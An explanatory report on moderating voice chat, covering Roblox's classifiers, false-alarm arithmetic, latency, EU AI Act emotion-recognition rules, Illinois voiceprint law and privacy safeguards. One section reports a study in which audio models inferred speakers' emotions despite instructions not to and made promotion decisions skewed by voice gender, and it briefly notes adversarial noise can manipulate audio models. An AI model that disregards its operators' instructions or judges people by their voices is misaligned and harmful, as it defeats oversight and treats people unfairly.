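| 2024 | 1 | 94.6 million | 2,400 hours | 30.9% | Over 2,000 |
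| 2025 | 8 | 120.2 million | Over 100,000 hours | 59.1% | 8,300 |
| 2026 | 30 | About 300 million | 279,000 hours | 67.9% | 10,000 |

The recall figures may come from different test sets, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Roblox got much of its early speed from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Its first candidate took 102 milliseconds to process a second of speech, while the distilled model took 50 and was about as accurate. The 2025 version was larger than its predecessor but used 20% to 30% less computing time on clips of 4 to 15 seconds, because it compressed the audio early in processing.

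Roblox also added voice activity detection, which cut the work by about 10% and helped with noisy microphones. But this filter can drop non-speech sounds, so a system that classifies audio directly can still miss them, as a transcript does.

Other companies can use the 2026 model for free, and it's now part of ROOST's collection of safety models. They would need to split long recordings first, because the software supplied with the model cuts off everything after 30 seconds. Otherwise, it would miss a threat at the end of a one-minute message.

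### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one clip in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Among 100,000 clips, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

An operator that acted on every flag would therefore be wrong more than 95% of the time. A second check can greatly reduce these errors. In the table, a slower model rechecks the flagged clips and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A person then reviews the clips that remain and keeps 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

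| Stage | Harmful clips still flagged | Harmless clips still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Second model | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |
| Human review | About 81 | About 2 | 98% |

The second model also cuts review time, from about 17 hours for all the first detector's flags to an hour and a half for those that remain, if each review takes 30 seconds. But it lowers recall, and the full system catches 81 of the 100 harmful clips. Neither the second model nor the reviewers can recover the five that the first detector missed.

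These figures are probably optimistic, because the harmless clips that the first detector wrongly flags are the ones the second model is most likely to flag too. If the second model flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, its precision would be about 18%. A second model that uses different evidence, such as the earlier conversation, is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first detector.

False alarms also accumulate as people talk. AWS estimates a 23% chance that its service would flag a harmless speaker at least once in five turns. At that rate, the chance would exceed 90% after 50 turns. Punishing people for a single flag would be hard to defend, so an operator could wait for several flags or have someone listen first.

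### Delay and cost

If someone screams in a live call, the other person hears it almost at once, but a detector needs some of the sound before it can classify it. Suppose it needs d seconds of sound, checks the audio every h seconds and takes c seconds to calculate a score. The verdict will arrive between

d + c and d + h + c

seconds after the scream begins. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, that is 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, by which time a short scream is over.

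Longer clips give the classifier more context but make it slower. Roblox chose a limit of 15 seconds because about three-quarters of its players' utterances are shorter than that. The classifier takes 50 milliseconds per second of speech, so it scores a full clip in 0.75 seconds. But if a player uses a slur at the start of a full clip, other players hear it about 15 seconds before the classifier returns a result.

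An operator can prevent this only by delaying the audio. A delay is easy to add to a voice message and usually acceptable in a one-way stream, but in a two-way call an extra second would make people talk over each other. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (Freeman, 2025) describes a system that removes only the offending segments of a live video and then resumes playback. It added a delay as long as one group of video frames. Freeman tested it on flashing lights, not speech, but a similar delay could give software time to mute a scream.

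A voice assistant can check its own speech more easily, since it can often do so before playing it. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks written replies sentence by sentence, shows how much the timing matters. Its average reply has 16 sentence-sized chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model stops after every chunk to wait for a verdict, the checks add

16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.

If the model writes the next chunk while each check runs, and writing a chunk takes at least 36 milliseconds, only the last check adds delay. An audio check could work the same way, but each chunk would need to contain enough sound to recognize a cue.

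Slower models are more practical as a second stage. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) reports that its fastest large language model took 694 milliseconds to judge a typed message, against a target of under 100, and recommends using such models for uncertain cases and appeals. This also saves money. If the second model costs 20 times as much per clip as the first but receives only 2% of the clips, it adds 40% to the cost. Running it on every clip would cost 20 times as much as the first model alone.

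Modulate's *Voice Chat Moderation Is More Than Mere Transcription* describes how ToxMod checks speech in three stages. A small model on the player's device screens all speech, larger models on a server check what looks suspicious, and people review the cases that remain. Modulate says this costs much less than transcribing everything but gives no figures.

### Blocking, muting and later review

Blocking is the only one of these responses that keeps the harmful sound from the listener. It suits voice messages and generated speech, where the software can finish its check before the audio plays. A false alarm blocks a harmless message, and its sender may not know why.

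Muting can limit harm in a live call even though the first seconds get through. It is most useful when the harm continues, as when someone plays deafening music to stop others from talking. Modulate also lists milder responses, including lowering the volume, warning the speaker and bleeping single words. An operator that isn't sure whether the noise is deliberate could lower the volume first, because doing so by mistake would do little damage.

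Later review can use the entire conversation and a person's judgment, so it is better for sarcasm, threats and anything that could lead to a ban. It can't undo what the listener heard, but it may prevent the next offense. Roblox said that after it began notifying players about their language, reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4%. It later said that US abuse reports had fallen by more than 50% per hour of speech, but it doesn't describe a comparison group. Other changes on the platform may explain part of that drop, and players may also have become less likely to report abuse.

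## What are the risks of analysing voices for moderation?

Software that analyzes voices can reveal who is speaking, misjudge their mood or treat them differently because of how they naturally sound. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of male voices but only 35% of female voices, although every voice said the same sentence. EU law already bans software that infers emotions from voices at work and in education, and strict duties for its use elsewhere begin in December 2027. These are good reasons not to punish people for an inferred emotion or keep records that identify their voices. Detecting screams or gunshots requires neither, so the reasons to avoid it are much weaker.

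### What models infer from a voice

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested what GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio could infer about a speaker's identity and emotions, and whether the voice affected the models' decisions. The identity test extends the earlier finding that GPT-4o could name some public figures from recordings. Gemini was less accurate than GPT-4o, ranging from 4% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 54% for the YouTuber Grant Sanderson, but it almost never declined to answer. Qwen2-Audio got no correct answers for eight of the 12 people, which the researchers attribute to its weaker abilities overall.

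A model is less likely to recognize an ordinary player, because far fewer recordings of them are online. But a platform can link recordings to accounts, so it could build a system that recognizes its users. Most moderation doesn't require identifying the speaker. An operator can use a classifier that returns only scores for types of violation, but it also needs to control who can run other software on the recordings.

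In the second experiment, 43 synthetic voices said "I consider myself a great construction worker" or a version of that sentence about selling makeup. The models decided whether to promote each speaker.

| Job | Model | Male voices promoted | Female voices promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Construction worker | Gemini | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Construction worker | Qwen2-Audio | 45.0% | 65.2% |
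| Makeup salesperson | GPT-4o | 45.0% | 26.0% |
| Makeup salesperson | Gemini | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Makeup salesperson | Qwen2-Audio | 95.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o favored men for both jobs, while Qwen2-Audio favored women. There were only 20 male and 23 female voices, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, and He and colleagues found little or no bias in some other versions of the test. But the voices clearly affected the decisions, because the researchers had removed randomness from the models' output, and the models would have produced the same result for every speaker from a transcript.

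The third experiment used 174 clips of actors saying neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The scenario was a legal workplace, where the models had instructions not to infer emotions. GPT-4o refused for 43% of the clips, and the other two models never refused. When GPT-4o and Gemini received only text, they refused every time. An operator therefore can't rely on instructions to stop an audio model from inferring a speaker's emotions.

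The models weren't very good at recognizing the emotions either. With two possible answers, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time when it answered, Gemini 60% and Qwen2-Audio 76%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini labeled 72% of the angry clips happy, and Qwen2-Audio labeled 45% of the happy clips angry. A platform that used Qwen2-Audio to find hostile players could mistake happy players for hostile ones and punish them.

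He and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system receives only the information it needs. A voice assistant that sets timers may need only a transcript. The principle is harder to apply to moderation, because the sound can determine whether speech is harmful, but it still helps. An operator could send the audio to a small detector that returns one score for screams, and send only the transcript to a general language model.

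He and colleagues also suggest altering features such as pitch to hide a speaker's identity, though this could remove some cues that a moderator needs. They warn that attackers can use specially designed noise to manipulate a model that receives raw audio. Transcribing the audio first doesn't fully prevent this, since researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on speech recognizers.

### Does anger sound the same in everyone?

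Scientists disagree about how reliably people's expressions reveal their emotions. In a 2001 experiment, Klaus Scherer and colleagues played listeners in nine countries recordings of German actors expressing anger, sadness, fear, joy or no emotion without using real words. Listeners chose the right answer 66% of the time, much more often than they would have by guessing. Accuracy ranged from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia, and tended to be lower where people spoke languages less similar to German.

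This is good evidence that people in different cultures share some ways of interpreting voices, but it also shows that culture makes a difference. Recognizing an actor's performance is also easier than working out what someone really feels. In a 2019 review of research on faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues concluded that people express the same emotion in many ways and that one expression can accompany several emotions.

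EU lawmakers had similar doubts. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes three weaknesses of emotion recognition listed in the Act's preamble. Emotion recognition has limited reliability, since an angry person may not sound angry. It lacks specificity, since someone who sounds angry may be excited or in pain. It also may not generalize from one group of people to another.

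Both sides of this dispute can be partly right. A detector that does better than guessing might show whether a game's voice chat is becoming more hostile overall, but still be too unreliable to justify suspending a particular player.

Moderators arguably only need to know whether a reasonable listener would feel threatened, which people can judge from a recording without knowing what the speaker feels. This is a better target for a classifier than the speaker's feelings, but listeners often disagree about which voices are threatening. A classifier trained on their judgments could also learn their prejudices, such as hearing more threat in a Cockney accent. A penalty is easier to defend if the words and the earlier conversation support the same interpretation as the tone.

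### When a loud or flat voice is misleading

People may speak loudly because they are hard of hearing or in a noisy room. Autism, Parkinson's disease, depression or concentrating on a second language can make a voice sound flat. A classifier trained on actors who shouted to portray anger could therefore label a loud speaker as aggressive, and one trained on actors who flattened their pitch to convey sarcasm could label an autistic player's sincere "nice job" as mockery.

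These mistakes are likely to happen repeatedly to the same people, so waiting for several flags before acting does less to prevent wrongful punishment. Suppose 1,000 harmless players each send ten messages, the detector wrongly flags 2% of all messages, and the platform punishes anyone with three flags. If every message is equally likely to be flagged, about one player will be punished. But if the same number of false flags falls entirely on 40 players whose voices trigger the detector half the time, about 38 of them will be punished.

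Published tests show differences between groups, but not always in the same direction. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, found signs of gender bias in two emotion classifiers trained on acted speech. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), which tests emotion recognition across datasets, reports eight pairs of anger scores for men and women, with higher scores for women in five pairs and for men in three. The gaps ranged from about 1 to 16 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier that favored women in one test will do so on its platform.

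There is less evidence on other groups. *CO-VADA* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias in emotion recognition, cites research showing that speech systems generally do worse with some accents, older voices and speakers with conditions such as dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow. Comparable figures are hard to find for how often moderation classifiers misjudge autistic speakers or speakers of particular dialects.

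Companies' own figures can also obscure large differences between groups. Amazon's minimum, 94% of harmless speech labeled correctly in every group, would still allow a false alarm rate of 6% for one group and 1% for another. The first group's harmless speech would then be wrongly flagged six times as often.

Transcript-based moderation can also be unfair, because speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In Meta's test, adding audio seemed to prevent some false alarms. A fair comparison would test transcript-based and audio-based systems on the same speakers and measure the errors for each group.

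Checking voice analysis for bias requires sensitive information that platforms often don't have, such as whether a speaker has a disability. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes these checks somewhat easier. It lets more companies use an exception that allows them to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

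### What EU law restricts

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. This data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, including their voice. The Act's rules take effect in stages.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
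| Duty to inform | Telling people when a system analyzes their emotions or sorts them by traits such as age or gender | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Requirements such as risk management and human oversight for emotion recognition that isn't banned | 2 December 2027 |

The ban doesn't cover ordinary game chat, but it could apply to voice moderation in an online class or on a company's internal calls. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of a call center that uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing fraud or monitoring staff for burnout.

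Emotion recognition can also break data protection law where the ban doesn't apply. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached several principles of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, by using AI to analyze the emotions of customers as well as employees. It ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions in its voice recordings.

Under the Act's preamble, detecting a raised voice or a whisper doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A filter that lowers the volume when someone shouts would therefore probably fall outside the definition, but one that labels the shout "furious" would meet it. Changing the label to an "angry attitude" wouldn't take the filter outside the definition, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which analyzed the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

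Threat detection is harder to classify. A system that uses tone to decide whether "You're dead when I see you tomorrow" is serious may be inferring the speaker's intention, and the definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions. The ban mentions only emotions, so it's unclear whether it covers a system that infers intentions at work or in education. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expects the Commission to adopt the final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026, and they may clarify this.

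The duty to inform already applies to emotion recognition in voice chat. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a company must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, by the time of their first exposure. The duty applies whether the analysis happens live or afterwards. In one of the Commission's examples, a pop-up before a computer game tells players that the system will capture their emotions from their faces. A similar message could work for voice chat, though a guest in the player's room might not see it.

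A system that estimates whether a speaker is a child can also trigger this duty to inform people, even if it isn't high-risk. Breaking it can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The Commission also warns that informing people doesn't by itself make the analysis lawful.

The 2026 amendments also leave a gap in the high-risk duties. A private company's system that is on the market before December 2027 has to meet these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. An operator could therefore keep using an older emotion detector without meeting them, while a competitor with a new detector would have to comply.

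### Why text is treated differently

A program that labels a voice "angry" is an emotion recognition system under the Act, but these rules don't cover a program that gives the same label to a written message, because the text isn't biometric data. This may seem odd, since either label could be wrong and either could lead to a suspension.

The distinction is partly justified. People can choose their words more easily than they can change their voices, and a voice can reveal their age, health or identity when they only meant to ask a teammate for help. But transcripts can contain personal information, so privacy law applies to them too. If software adds "[angry]" to a transcript based on the speaker's voice, the exception for text presumably doesn't apply.

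### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act focuses on identity rather than emotion, and it covers voiceprints but excludes writing samples. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the data, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one.

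Data extracted from a recording to identify the speaker can be a voiceprint, though an ordinary recording isn't. A platform that stored vectors of banned users' voices and compared newcomers' voices with them would therefore face a clear legal risk. It would need consent from the newcomers too, because the comparison requires extracting a vector from each of their voices.

The law is less clear for a general audio model that can recognize speakers but isn't used to do so. He et al. describe a 2024 case in which a federal court let a claim against Meta proceed because its services allegedly could match users' voices to biometric profiles, even if the company hadn't used them to identify the plaintiff. The court did not rule on whether Meta had broken the law. Courts also haven't settled whether the numbers inside an audio model count as voiceprints.

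Damages can be large. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each fingerprint scan without consent was a separate violation. In 2024, the state limited damages to one award per person for repeated collection by the same method. A platform with a million affected users in Illinois could still face claims of $1 billion for negligent violations.

A court rejected a claim against Facebook partly on the grounds that the law shouldn't impose "extraordinary burdens on businesses". Facebook would have needed consent from anyone who appeared in an uploaded photo. A platform might make a similar argument about a stranger's voice in the background of a call, but it would be less convincing for account holders, because the platform can easily ask them for consent.

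### Which safeguards help

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis on the user's device | Sending every harmless conversation to the company | Phones run smaller models, and users may tamper with them |
| Short retention | Leaks and later misuse of recordings | Late appeals have no recording to rely on |
| Human review before any penalty | Automatic punishment for a tone of voice | Staff hear private speech and may have biases of their own |
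| Appeals with the recording | Penalties based on a wrong transcript or score | The company must store the clip, which may include other people's voices |

On-device analysis works best for simple tasks. A phone could check for a scream and upload a few seconds of audio only when a scream seemed likely. Harder checks may still need a server, and He and colleagues note that earlier methods for transcribing speech privately made the results less accurate or less useful. The platform would still have to tell speakers if software on their phones inferred their emotions.

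Using acoustic scores only to choose clips for human review is probably the most useful safeguard against misjudged tone. The operator can then use a detector that is too unreliable for automatic penalties. But a reviewer who sees the label "aggressive" before listening may hear aggression they wouldn't otherwise have noticed. The operator could hide the label until the reviewer has made a first judgment, and regularly mix in clips that the detector didn't flag. Those clips would also help the operator estimate how much harm the detector misses.

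Deleting recordings quickly can make appeals unfair, because users can't use a deleted recording to contest a decision. An operator could delete unflagged audio within minutes and keep flagged clips until the deadline for appeals. Any voiceprints would need a separate deletion schedule. Illinois requires companies to destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

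An appeal should let the user hear the clip and explain it, for example by saying that they have a speech disorder or that the shouting came from a television. The platform shouldn't require people to disclose a disability before it corrects a mistake, since many would rather accept a short suspension than disclose one. It should also consider the privacy of other speakers on the recording, who may include the person who reported the abuse. Muting them would protect their privacy but could remove the laughter that shows the remark was a joke.
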